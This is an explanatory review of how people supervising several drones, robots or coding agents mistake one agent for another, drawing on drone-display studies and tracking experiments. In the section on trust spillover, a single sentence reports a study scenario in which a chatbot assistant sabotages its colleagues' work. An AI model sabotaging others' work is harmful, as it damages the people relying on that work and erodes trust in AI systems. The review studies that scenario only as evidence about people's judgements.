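# How people confuse one autonomous agent with another when supervising several, and interface designs that reduce the confusion

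## What it means to confuse one agent with another

An autonomous agent is a robot, vehicle or software system that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human command. A supervisor watches several such agents at once and steps in when one of them needs it. Rescue crews supervise drones this way, and programmers have begun to do the same with coding assistants. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run assistants in parallel, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. A supervisor of several agents can know what happened but be wrong about which agent did it, a mistake that is impossible with only one agent.

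In a search for a missing hiker, a supervisor watches four drones, coloured red, blue, green and purple, on a map with a column of video feeds down the side. Within about ten seconds, the red drone detects mist and flies lower and slower, the blue one detects a person and follows, the green one turns for home on a low battery, and the purple one reroutes around a hospital's no-fly zone. The supervisor takes in most of this. She then sees on the video that the "person" is a ball and decides to call off the drone following it, but she sends the order to purple by mistake, so blue keeps following the ball and purple stops searching its stretch of woodland.

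The search is invented, but the four behaviours come from a search-and-rescue display. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested that display with recorded missions in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. One viewer described "trying to figure out which color was which drone".

### Mental models and situation awareness

The supervisor in the scene acted on her mental model, her picture of what each agent is doing, can do and will do next. The term comes from cognitive psychology, and researchers use it loosely. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that some studies investigate people's mental models through interviews and others through prediction tests, drawings or card sorting, and that each method assumes something different about what a mental model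 is. That makes the results hard to compare. In their example of a wrong model, a user working with a single coding agent believes that it cannot read the files listed in .gitignore (a list of files that a version-control program should ignore), and so may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. With four drones, a supervisor's model can also be wrong because she attributes to one drone what is true of another, even if every belief she holds is true of some drone.

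Situation awareness has a tighter definition, and much of this literature follows the 1995 account by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels. *FleetScape* (2026), a design for supervising drone fleets on a mixed-reality table, applies them to this job. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements, such as seeing that the red drone in the search has dropped and slowed. Level 2 is understanding what they mean, in this case that mist is the reason. Level 3 is anticipating what comes next, in this case that the drone will finish its sector late. At each level, the knowledge is about a particular drone. If the supervisor thinks the green drone met the mist, she will expect the delay in the wrong sector, even though every event she noticed did happen.

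*FleetScape* criticizes many existing displays for splitting camera feeds, telemetry (the readings a drone sends back) and maps across separate panels, which makes it hard to keep a coherent picture. Each time operators match information across panels, they can also attribute a reading to the wrong drone.

Endsley lists eight "demons", design problems that damage situation awareness. One is the errant mental model, in which a person forms a wrong picture of the situation and may then use it to interpret new information. Calling this a design problem makes whoever builds the display partly responsible for it. In an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Endsley attributes inadequate mental models to both inexperience and the introduction of automation, and adds that workers without a solid model will predict outcomes poorly.

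The blue-and-purple mistake is harder to place in her taxonomy of errors. The version in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* puts misperceived data and memory loss at level 1, and the use of an incorrect mental model at level 2. The supervisor may have misread a colour, read it correctly and then forgotten it, or seen everything and still believed that purple was doing the tracking. The taxonomy has no separate category for a true fact attached to the wrong agent. The cause matters to a designer, because a more legible colour does little for a supervisor who read the colour correctly and forgot it ten seconds later.

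### Four errors

Confusing one agent with another does the most harm when the supervisor has to act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents can take wrong actions with serious or irreversible consequences, that reviewing the finished output does not reliably catch these actions, and that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. People therefore have to judge the agents while they run. A supervisor doing this can confuse one agent with another in at least four ways.

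Misattribution means crediting one agent's action to another, as happened in the search described earlier. Long and colleagues found it among their developers, who lost track of which session was working on which feature. One developer concentrated on the details in a second window and, on returning to the first, could neither remember nor find the instructions given there. A supervisor who stops the wrong agent halts good work and leaves the bad work running, and she may stop looking for the problem because she believes she has dealt with it.

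Merging means mistaking several agents for one, which happens easily when they all answer through the same chat window. Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026), in *Who Did What?*, imagine a delivery manager who needs a customer report with charts. One agent computes the sales figures and another builds the report from them, but she may not know which agents took part. If a chart is wrong because the figures are wrong, she has only "the assistant" to correct, so she asks it to redraw the chart and doesn't notice the agent that miscalculated. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) proposes labeling every step with the name and role of the sub-agent that carried it out, along the lines of "Curator: retrieved competitor coverage", so that users can tell which part of the work to check again.

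A supervisor can also misplace blame, holding the wrong agent responsible for an outcome despite knowing which agent took each action. Suppose a planning agent tells a coding agent to clear the wrong database. The trace, the recorded sequence of the agents' steps, messages and tool calls, lists the deletion under the coding agent's name. If the supervisor responds by rewriting only the coding agent's instructions, the planner can still give another bad instruction. *VerifyMAS* (2026), a method that uses a language model to find the agent responsible for a failure, includes two rules against misplaced blame. The model must not name an agent merely because it appears near the error. It also must not name an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless its own action contributed to the failure.

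Trust spillover means judging one agent's reliability by another agent's record. It can happen even when the supervisor knows which agent did what. For example, she may know that the blue agent mistook a ball for a person, but still start double-checking the red agent, whose detections have been right all day. That leaves her less attention for the other agents. Spillover could also cause too much trust, if the good records of three agents lead her not to check a fourth that is making mistakes.

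Some of the evidence for spillover concerns judgements of moral character. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found that people who read about one chatbot assistant sabotaging its colleagues' work then thought less of the morals of chatbot assistants in general. A supervisor could share that opinion without expecting more errors from any of them. Manoli and colleagues also summarise 13 experiments by Longoni and others that are more relevant because they concern errors. After reading about a wrong decision in a government welfare programme, people generalised from an AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they did from a human's failure to other humans.

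### Counting the mistakes

Misattribution is the easiest of these errors to count because the supervisor's account can be checked against a log of what each agent did. For example, someone could ask the supervisor after the search what the drones did and which drone did each thing.

| What happened | Drone that did it | Supervisor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detected mist, flew lower and slower | Red | Red |
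| Detected a "person", began to follow | Blue | Purple |
| Ran low on battery, flew home | Green | Green |
| Rerouted around a no-fly zone | Purple | Does not recall it |

She recalls three of the four actions, so her recall is 3/4, or 75%. She assigns two of those three to the right agent, so her attribution accuracy is 2/3, or about 67%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all four actions that she both remembers and assigns correctly, which is 2/4, or 50%.

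Someone who remembered the same three actions but guessed independently which of the four drones did each one would be right 25% of the time on average, compared with the supervisor's 67%. If we assume that for each action the supervisor either knows the drone or guesses evenly among all four, her accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, where *k* is the share she knows. This equals 2/3 when *k* is 5/9, so on that assumption she knows about 56% of the answers, and the rest of her correct answers are lucky guesses.

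The baseline for guessing rises if the supervisor can work by elimination. If she is sure that each drone acted exactly once and has matched two actions to the right drones, only two drones remain for the third action, and a blind guess is right half the time. One person's score on one mission is also weak evidence. Someone who guesses blindly on all three actions has a 10/64 chance, or about 16%, of getting at least two right, so an experiment needs many actions or many people to distinguish a score like 67% from guessing.

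A general awareness score can hide this confusion. If we grade the supervisor on whether she knew that there was mist, that a drone had reported a person, that a battery had run low and that a route had changed, and she knew three of the four, she scores 75%. Another supervisor who remembered the same three events but named the wrong drone for each would also score 75%, because the score doesn't measure whether she knew which drone was involved.

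The score can even rise while identification gets worse. Imagine an old display that leaves people remembering two of the four actions, both with the right drone, and a new one that leaves them remembering three, two of them with the right drone. Awareness has gone up from 50% to 75% and attribution accuracy has come down from 100% to 67%. The people using the new display hold no more correct facts about particular drones than before, and they have picked up a false one. That may be a bad trade, because someone who knows that she missed something can check the screen, while someone with a confident wrong answer has no reason to. (Attribution accuracy misleads too if it stands alone. A supervisor who remembers a single action and places it correctly scores 100%.)

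The wrong answers are also worth keeping, because a grid with the true agent down the side and the named agent across the top shows whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in one pair. If nearly all of them are swaps between blue and purple, the likely cause is that the two colours look alike, which is easy to fix.

The other errors need different tests. To detect merging, an experimenter can ask how many agents took part. To measure trust spillover, she needs two groups who watch red perform identically, only one of which also sees blue fail. Both groups then estimate how often red is right, and the difference between their estimates is the spillover. That difference may be justified, because if red and blue run the same vision software, a failure in blue is a good reason to doubt red. Misplaced blame is harder to detect because a log of actions does not establish who was responsible,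 so the experimenter has to plant the fault herself or find judges who agree on what caused the failure.

### Two instruments that recur

Most studies of supervision measure something broader than these errors. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, write that operational testing has no single standard method or metric even for situation awareness, so its treatment varies and is sometimes poor. *FleetScape* mentions "fan-out", an estimate of how many drones one person can control, based on activity time and interaction time. Fan-out does not measure confusion between drones, since a supervisor may have time for every drone and still address the wrong one.

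In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation partway through, usually blanks the screens, asks questions about the situation at that moment, and compares the answers with what was really going on. This avoids asking people to rate their own awareness, which they are badly placed to do because they can't report what they failed to notice. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley examined whether stopping the task disturbs it and found in two studies that the questioning was not intrusive. However, blanking the screens makes the exercise partly a memory test, and a supervisor who has forgotten which drone is following someone might need only a glance at the screen to find out.

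Whether SAGAT catches misattribution depends on what the experimenter asks. "Has any drone reported a person?" tests awareness of an event, while "Which drone reported the person?" and "What is blue doing now?" test attribution. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang placed a brief text beside each drone, expecting it to make people less likely to confuse one drone's actions with another's. They then froze the video, as in SAGAT, and graded how well viewers understood the events and the drones' responses, but they did not separately count how often viewers named the wrong drone.

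NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, measures how heavy the work felt to the person doing it. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten workload factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to supervisory control and aircraft simulation. The index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings. To set the weights, the person compares every pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The scorer multiplies each rating by the number of times its scale was picked, then divides the total by 15. Many researchers use a "raw" version that skips the weights. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang used the raw version and left out physical demand because their viewers only watched a screen.

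The NASA Task Load Index (TLX) measures subjective workload, which is a poor guide to whether a supervisor has confused one agent with another. A supervisor who has swapped two drones without noticing feels no extra strain until the mistake surfaces, and one who keeps four drones apart may have to work hard to do so and report a heavy load. NASA calls the index the gold standard, but HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a George Mason University page on scales for human-robot interaction, gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice in building a scale.

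## A search-and-rescue display that puts explanations beside each drone

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang built their explanations into DroneResponse, a system for running emergency missions with several small drones at once. Each drone has a camera and onboard software that recognises people and bad weather, and changes its behaviour without waiting for approval. To overrule a bad decision, the supervisor has to learn quickly what a drone has done and why, often while another drone is making its own decision.

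This work led to the best-known remedy for confusing one agent with another, which is to show a few words next to each drone. The idea is sensible, but the experiment tested something else, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest.

### How the text ended up beside the drone

Besides the map of coloured drones, the screen had a side panel with each drone's status and video. For every decision a drone might make, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang worked out what a supervisor would need to know: the event (for example, mist), the drone's response (flying lower and slower) and the reason (to see better). Their first prototype showed a short notice of the event next to the drone's icon on the map. A larger box, coloured to match the icon, gave the response, the reason and the changes in speed and altitude, and had buttons for suspending or reconfiguring the behaviour.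 Both appeared automatically because the supervisor would have little time to ask for them.

The researchers then showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 final-year students from a course on drone software, who wrote down what they thought was happening and suggested improvements. The video feeds were clips from YouTube and the researchers' own drones, some with added weather effects. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them.

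Agrawal and Cleland-Huang made four changes in response. One student had complained that the pieces of an explanation were scattered across the screen, so the researchers added frames from the drone's video to the large box, where the supervisor could check the drone's decision without looking elsewhere. To reduce reading, they showed that box only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold. Otherwise, the drone's entry in the side panel just got a coloured border. For emergencies, they added a blinking controller icon and the words "Needs Human Control".

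The remaining change, the event-action pair, was the one aimed at confusion between drones. Several students had found the explanations slow to read and wanted shorter ones. The researchers moved the description of the drone's response from the large box to the pop-up beside the icon, together with the event that caused it. A supervisor could now read beside the red drone that it had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. The researchers wrote that placing the text there "reduces the likelihood that users will confuse one sUAS' autonomous actions with another's" (an sUAS is a small unmanned aerial system, or drone).

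In the first prototype, a supervisor who saw "mist" beside one drone and "person" beside another had to look in two boxes elsewhere to learn how each had responded, and only the colours showed which box belonged to which drone. Psychologists call the added difficulty of combining information from different places split attention. With the event-action pair, she no longer had to match responses to drones. But the change was smaller than it sounds, because the first prototype already showed the event notice beside the drone, and the students who could not keep up had that help.

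### Five short missions

To evaluate the new version, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recorded five missions of about 90 seconds each. They recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and showed each one a single video chosen at random. Seven people with drone experience, including pilots and developers, watched all five in random order. All the viewers had to imagine they were emergency responders in charge of monitoring the search. Each video froze after a drone explained its behaviour, and the viewer described the situation in writing and answered multiple-choice questions about it.

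The analysis covers 78 crowd workers, although the paper's other figures give 75 (109 people passed the screening and the researchers discarded 34 responses). They discarded 31 of the 34 for being vague or irrelevant. That is a normal precaution with crowd workers, but in a study of awareness it may also remove people who were vague because they didn't know what the drones were doing, which would make the display look clearer than it was.

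| Video | What happened | Crowd workers aware of every active drone's behaviour | Mission status perceived correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One drone took a ball for a person and followed it | 87.5% | 23% | 66 |
| 2 | One drone met real mist and flew lower and slower | 100% | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| 3 | One drone reported mist that wasn't there, another followed a real person; brief explanations | 64% | 39.5% | 86 |
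| 4 | The same two events as in video 3; detailed explanations | 48% | 32% | 84.5 |
| 5 | One drone failed to return home and asked for human control, another changed its route | 70% | 49% | 74 |

With a single active drone, nearly everyone knew what it was doing. With two, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events and both responses when the explanations were brief, compared with 48% when they were detailed. Most people noticed at least one of the two. In the brief version, 88% fully understood that a drone had detected a person. In the detailed version, 87% noticed the report of mist, but only 25% realised that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking. That 25% seems inconsistent with the 48%, since anyone who understood both responses should have known that one drone was now tracking. The experts did better with the brief version, where six of the seven were aware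 of both drones' actions.

The most common complaint was speed, which came up 22 times. One crowd worker saw the drones "all doing separate things and too quickly for me to understand", and seems to have known that several were busy without knowing which was doing what. Four people using the improved display had trouble switching between the map and the side panel, where they had to match each drone to its video by colour. The event-action pair had attached the text to the drone on the map, but each drone still appeared in two places, so anyone checking its report against its video had to find the right feed first.

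Median workload was practically the same with brief explanations (86) as with detailed ones (84.5), and the small difference favored the detailed ones. These scores don't fit Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's claim that the event-action pairs lowered cognitive load. Viewers rated Video 5 easier, at 74, even though it also had two active drones. The researchers attribute this to viewers not having to look from the map to the video panel. It was also the only one of the three two-drone videos without a false report, which may have mattered as much.

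### What the comparison tested

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that event-action pairing helped people "maintain a clear separation between the distinct autonomous actions of multiple sUAS". The experiment can't support this. Videos 3 and 4 differed in how much explanation the viewer got, and no video put the brief text somewhere away from the drones, such as the side panel, so the effect of its position can't be isolated. People may have done better with the brief version simply because they had less to read in 90 seconds.

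The researchers also didn't count how many viewers noticed both events but attributed each to the wrong drone.

Even the benefit of brevity is uncertain, because the groups were small. If we divide 78 crowd workers evenly among five videos, we get about 16 each. The difference between 64% and 48% is 16 points, and with 16 people per group its standard error is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 16 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 16) = √0.03 ≈ 0.17, or 17 points.

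The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from roughly −18 to +50 points, so brief explanations may have helped a lot or done some harm.

Sixteen is only the average group size. Group sizes must have varied, because no whole number of people out of 16 comes to 48%. The smallest group that could produce that figure has 21 people. Even if all 78 people had watched one of these two videos, 39 for each, the interval would still include zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 points, an experimenter would need about 150 people per video.

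An experimenter could test the remedy directly by showing one group the brief text beside the drones and another group the same text in the side panel, then comparing their attribution accuracy. Two more groups could see detailed text, one in each position, to test whether position matters more when there is a lot to read.

Such a test might well find more confusion than the awareness scores suggest. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang noticed that viewers correctly reported about four details on average, regardless of the number of events, and recommend showing no more than four at a time. Two event-action pairs already contain four details. Unless people remember each pair as a single item, they have no room left to remember which drone each pair belongs to.

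### Believing a drone that is wrong

The study is more informative about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite available evidence against it. When a lone drone was right about the mist, crowd workers scored 62.5% on mission-status questions about the conditions, the drone's speed and altitude, and whether its action was justified. When a lone drone followed a ball it had mistaken for a person, they scored 23%. Five of the seven experts also believed there was a person in the scene.

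This error is separate from misattribution, and putting the text next to the drone does not prevent it. A viewer who reports that the blue drone has found a person and is following them has identified the right drone but repeated its mistake. An adjacent explanation could even improve attribution while spreading false beliefs, if it is easier to absorb than the video that contradicts it.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang go further and conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse. They may be right, but all their videos included an explanation, so they had no videos without one to compare against. The two single-drone videos also differed in more than whether the drone was right. Crowd workers mentioned trouble recognising objects in the video feed 15 times, and ten of those comments were about the video with the ball. Some viewers probably couldn't see that it was a ball. If so, they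 trusted the drone because they had no evidence that it was wrong, which is more reasonable than trusting it despite such evidence.

People checked less when more than one drone needed checking. With one active drone, over 80% of the crowd workers looked at its video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported at once in videos 3 and 4, most looked at one feed and only about 20% looked at both. The experts also had to choose what to check. In video 3, all seven confirmed that the person was real, but only two noticed that the other drone was wrong about the mist.

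The rule for showing the large box could make this worse. The box included video frames to help the supervisor catch mistakes, but it appeared only when the drone's confidence was low. In video 3, the drone was confident that there was mist when there was none, so the display left out the frames that might have exposed the error. The frames might not have helped, though, since people who saw the detailed boxes in video 4 perceived slightly less of the mission status correctly. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest that when a drone seems unsure, its explanation should prompt the supervisor to look at the video and confirm or reject the decision. They did not test this, and it would not help when a drone is confident but wrong.

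### Warnings, detail and the number of robots

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's viewers watched recordings and could not give orders. The researchers planned an interactive study with more experts. A later paper on the same system, *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), presents a framework for the software that connects people and drones, and describes how the system collects each drone's current state to explain situations involving several drones. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies where the event-action text appears on the screen and counts how often people name the wrong drone.

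This is partly because of what researchers usually measure. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*, a review of about 100 papers meant to inform US aviation rules, found that experiments on supervising several drones typically measured how many targets people detected, how fast they responded, and how they rated their workload, trust and awareness. None of these measures shows how often people mistook one drone for another. However, several experiments since 2021 have varied factors that should affect confusion, such as where a warning appears, how much an agent explains and how many agents there are.

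*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to addressing where explanations should go. Its 22 participants, mostly students, watched three or six simulated robots follow planned paths across a map. Every five seconds a robot began to veer off course, and six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped. In half the trials an orange warning icon appeared beside the straying robot's entry in a side list, and in the other half people had to spot the deviation on the map. The warnings led people to correct a stray robot about two seconds sooner on average with six robots, and about one second sooner with three.

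Participants reacted faster with warnings, but more than half said they then watched the list and used the map only to steer robots back. Some lost their overview of the other robots, and one described dealing with a warning straight away, then returning to the list to find that another robot had gone astray. Five participants asked for warnings on the map itself, which is roughly what DroneResponse does, but Bahodi and colleagues didn't build that version. Their warning appeared next to the robot's name in the list, far from the robot on the map, so telling a designer to put warnings "next to the agent" is ambiguous when the agent appears on the screen twice. To send a robot back, participants had to select it in the list and then click on its path on the map. They could pick the wrong robot each time they did this, which was every few seconds, but the researchers' nine performance measures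 don't include how often that happened.

Some evidence on the amount of explanation points the other way from DroneResponse. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 22 students worked with an assistant that recommends unmanned vehicles for a job and a system that keeps ships on course. In one condition, the agents only gave a recommendation or flagged an abnormal reading. In the other, they also showed the reasoning behind it. With the reasoning, the students' accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%, and their workload ratings fell from about 42 to 36.

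The likely explanation is that the extra information served different purposes in the two studies. Xu and colleagues' assistant showed the scores it had calculated for each vehicle, which the students would otherwise have had to work out themselves when new information came in. The detailed boxes in DroneResponse added speed and altitude figures that a supervisor didn't need when deciding whether to step in. So "keep it brief" is probably too simple a rule. A longer explanation can be worth the space if it saves the supervisor a step, although we can't tell from either study whether it also makes her more likely to attribute the reasoning to the wrong agent.

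Xu and colleagues also tested whether two agents are harder to supervise at once than in turn, giving 12 students the same total amount of work either way. Workload ratings rose from about 40 to 48 when both agents ran together, and self-rated awareness fell from about 25 to 17. Those awareness ratings fell further when the two agents were of different kinds. Such agents may well have been easier to tell apart even so. Mix-ups the students hadn't noticed would not have lowered their self-ratings.

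With larger fleets, supervisors seem to lose track of individual drones before they lose track of the mission. In a test reported in *FleetScape*, six drone pilots inspected simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones and answered SAGAT questions along the way. Their scores for the state of the drones fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. Their scores for the progress of the mission fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.71 and 0.70. Most of the questions were about numbers of drones or the state of buildings, so pilots could answer them without knowing which drone was which. The question closest to attribution was what had stopped each of the halted drones, and scores on it fell from 0.88 to 0.56, then rose slightly to 0.59. Six pilots are too few to put much weight on any of these figures.

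Some of the pilots wanted colours instead of numbers to tell the drones apart. DroneResponse could do that with four drones, but there are not enough easily distinguished colours for 15. *FleetScape* suggests colouring groups of drones instead. A pilot could then find the right group quickly, but all the drones in it would look the same, which might make it easier to pick the wrong one.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of drones in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. Six pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised simulated fleets with a target of either 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 drones in the air. Workload, estimated from body sensors and eye tracking, did not differ significantly between the two, and the pilots answered more than 92% of the awareness questions correctly in every condition. Adams and colleagues say that this debunks the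 theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That claim is too strong, because the study had only six pilots and they all supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice with the smaller one.

The pilots' task better explains the result. Wing's drones take orders and deliver them without help, so the pilots in these trials could only pause the system, and they spent most of their time watching for crewed aircraft. Because a pause applied to the whole fleet, they could not send a command to the wrong drone, however many there were. *FleetScape*'s pilots, by contrast, had to rescue particular drones that had lost their position signal, and bigger fleets had more such failures. The number of agents probably matters less than how often the supervisor has to deal with a particular one. If so, designers can reduce the harm from confusion by giving the supervisor fewer reasons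 to single out an agent, as well as by labelling the agents better.

Eye movements give the most direct sign of confusion. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) had five military helicopter pilots in a simulator assign tasks to up to seven drones with names like White and Pink. Pilots occasionally received a message to look at a particular drone, and cameras recorded where they looked. They looked at the drone almost at once when they had a clear idea of where it was. When they were less sure, they often looked at a different object first and then went straight to the right one.

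Shillig and colleagues did not report how often these swaps happened. The median time pilots took to find the drone was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three and between 0.54 and 0.75 with four to seven, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The swaps did no damage, because the pilots had the map in front of them and could correct themselves in a fraction of a second. A supervisor who gives the order before she looks, or has to answer from memory, can't correct herself this way. The pilots' first glance also tended to go to whatever they had handled most recently. If the same is true of orders, a supervisor who has just finished with the purple drone is more likely to send it an order she meant for the blue one.

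## Laboratory experiments on losing track of which is which

Psychologists, unlike most of the drone researchers, have counted mix-ups for decades. Their experiments use much simpler materials, such as drifting circles, cartoon animals and trivia statements. In some, people follow moving objects and then say which is which. In others, they remember a piece of information and say where it came from. People often keep track of an object but forget which one it is, or remember the information but forget its source.

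### Following objects without knowing their names

The standard tracking task is multiple object tracking. Pylyshyn (2006) describes a typical trial in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking (MOT)*. Eight identical circles appear on a screen. Four flash a few times to mark them as targets, then look like the others again. All eight move about at random for several seconds, often passing over one another. When they stop, the viewer clicks on the four she believes are the targets. People can follow four or five targets among as many other objects for up to 10 seconds with 85% to 95% accuracy.

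Because the circles look alike, the viewer can only succeed by following each target from its flash to its final position. In the first of the two papers, *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), Pylyshyn tested whether viewers also know which target is which. He gave each target an identity at the start, such as a number inside the circle that then disappeared, and asked for it at the end. People did badly even on targets they had followed correctly, although following a target would seem to be enough to know which one it is. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (Ayare and Srivastava, 2024) reports that in the 10-second trials, people found 70% of the targets but gave the right identity for only 30%. So they correctly identified about 43% (30/70) of the targets they had found, against 25% for blind guessing.

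The viewers confused targets with each other more often than they confused a target with one of the other circles. Pylyshyn's explanation is that people suppress the objects they are not following. If so, the targets are the only objects left to confuse. In his later experiments, viewers were worse at noticing a small red dot on a nontarget than on a target or in empty space.

Some of the swaps happened when two targets passed close to each other, but people also make them when the targets stay apart. Ayare and Srivastava ran trials in which circles changed places rapidly but never came within four degrees of each other (about two or three finger-widths at arm's length). Each of the 12 viewers first found a speed at which they could follow the targets without losing any, and the researchers discarded every trial in which a viewer still lost one. In the remaining trials, viewers gave the wrong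 identity 15% of the time with three targets and 20% with four. With two targets the figure was 6%, which was not reliably different from zero.

### "Where is the zebra?"

Drones on a map have colours and coding agents have names, so a supervisor's task is closer to following objects that look different than identical ones. In *Tracking unique objects*, Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues (2007) showed viewers eight different cartoon animals moving in front of a grid of 20 cactuses. Four animals blinked to mark them as targets, and then all eight moved from cactus to cactus, for 13 to 20 seconds in most of the experiments. Viewers could see which animal was which until the end, when all eight hid behind cactuses. They then had to click either on every cactus that hid a target or on the one that hid a particular animal, such as the zebra.

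The two questions are not equally easy to guess, so Horowitz and colleagues converted the answers to both into *k*, the number of animals a viewer was really following. For the question about one animal, with four targets, the probability of a correct click is

*p* = *k*/4 + (1 − *k*/4) / (20 − *k*).

A viewer asked to find the zebra answers correctly if it is one of the *k* animals she is following. Otherwise, she guesses among the cactuses that don't hide one of those *k*. In the second experiment, viewers were right 56% of the time, which gives a *k* of about 2.1. When the same viewers were asked where all the targets were, *k* was 3.4.

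| Targets | Animals located | Animals identified | Of the clicks that hit a target, share on the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, different on each trial | 2.9 | 1.6 | 76% |
| The same four throughout | 3.4 | 2.1 | 76% |
| The same four, trial length more variable | 3.4 | 2.6 | 85% |
| The same four, viewer doesn't know which question will come | 3.4 | 2.2 | 70% |
| All eight animals | 5.8 | 2.6 | 46% |

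Most of these experiments had only eight viewers, but viewers scored lower on identification than on location in every experiment. The gap was just as wide when viewers could not tell which question was coming, so they had not simply ignored identities because they expected a question about locations.

The last row is the most worrying for anyone supervising a large team. People could locate more animals when the number of targets doubled, but they could still identify fewer than three. When asked to find a particular animal out of eight, they clicked a wrong animal in 39% of trials and the right one in 33%.

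Distinct appearance does help. In another of the experiments, viewers located 3.1 targets when all the animals were different and 2.5 when all were identical. Horowitz and colleagues think this is because someone who loses track of the zebra can look for it again. When each target had an identical twin among the nontargets, the advantage disappeared and viewers located only 2.3. They could also identify 0.7 fewer animals when there were twins. So an unusual icon is of little use to a supervisor if something else on the screen has the same one.

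People may also need a reason to use differences in appearance. *The Categorical Distinction Between Targets and Distractors Facilitates Tracking* reports mostly no benefit from them when viewers never had to report identities, but its pictures were also small and fast, which may have hidden an effect.

Familiarity makes a larger difference. Pinto, Howe and colleagues (2010), in *The more often you see an object*, asked eight people to find each of four target animals by name. They put about 64% in the right place when the animals changed from trial to trial, and about 81% when the same animals came back every time. The recurring animals are something like named agents that a supervisor works with every day, and the changing ones are like a fresh set of sessions opened each morning.

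### Why identities slip

Oksama and Hyönä (2008), in *Dynamic binding of identity and location information*, explain the gap with a model in which people follow several locations at once but attach identities to them one at a time. The viewer keeps a rough record of where four or five objects are. To know that the object in the upper left is the zebra, she has to turn her attention to it, recognise it and store the pairing of "zebra" with "upper left" in a short-term memory that holds only a few pairings. While she does the same for the lion, the zebra keeps moving and its stored pairing goes out of date.

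In this model, the error in a pairing grows with the object's speed and with the time since the viewer last checked it. *The Predictive utility of the model of multiple identity tracking* (Hope, 2009) applied the model to a task based on air traffic control, in which people followed moving strings of three letters and three digits for 20 seconds, then searched for one of them. The search took longer when there were more strings, as the model predicts, but Hope did not measure how often people chose the wrong string.

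Eye movements fit the model well. *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* (Hyönä, Li and Oksama, 2019) reviews studies in which people following identical objects often rested their eyes on the empty space between them, while people following distinct objects looked from one target to the next. In one experiment with faces, seeing the other faces in peripheral vision did not improve accuracy. When a computer hid every face except the one the viewer was looking at, accuracy was 69.5%, practically the same as the 69.3% with all the faces visible. When it hid only the face the viewer was looking at, accuracy fell to 62.3%, no better than with every face hidden.

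Viewers directed 89% of their glances at the targets when the targets were faces, but 73% when they were coloured discs, which people can recognise without looking straight at them. A revised version of the model, *Model of Multiple Identity Tracking (MOMIT) 2.0*, therefore proposes that people track targets more one at a time when identities depend on fine detail, and more simultaneously when they don't. This supports distinguishing agents by colour rather than by small text or a detailed picture, as long as there are few enough agents for the colours to stay distinct.

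### Remembering what was said but not who said it

Supervisors often have to identify which agent did something minutes or days later, when the agent's activity is no longer on the screen. They then depend on source memory, the memory of where, when and how one learned something. Psychologists distinguish it from item memory, which is only knowing that one has encountered something before.

According to the leading theory, the source monitoring framework, people usually infer where a memory came from using other details they remember, such as how the thing looked, where they were, or how much effort it took them. If two sources leave similar memories, these details don't distinguish them, so people guess.

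When people misremember who said something, their wrong guesses can show which sources they treat as alike. The "Who said what?" method, which Shelley Taylor and colleagues introduced in 1978, uses these mistakes. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues adapted it to AI in *Who—or What—Told You?* (2026). People read or hear statements from several speakers, then take a surprise test on who said each one. Someone who remembers that the speaker was a woman, but not which woman, will guess among the women. If people confuse speakers more often within a category than across categories, they noticed and remembered the category. Researchers have found this pattern for gender and age. For example, people mix up two women, or two men, more than they mix up a woman and a man.

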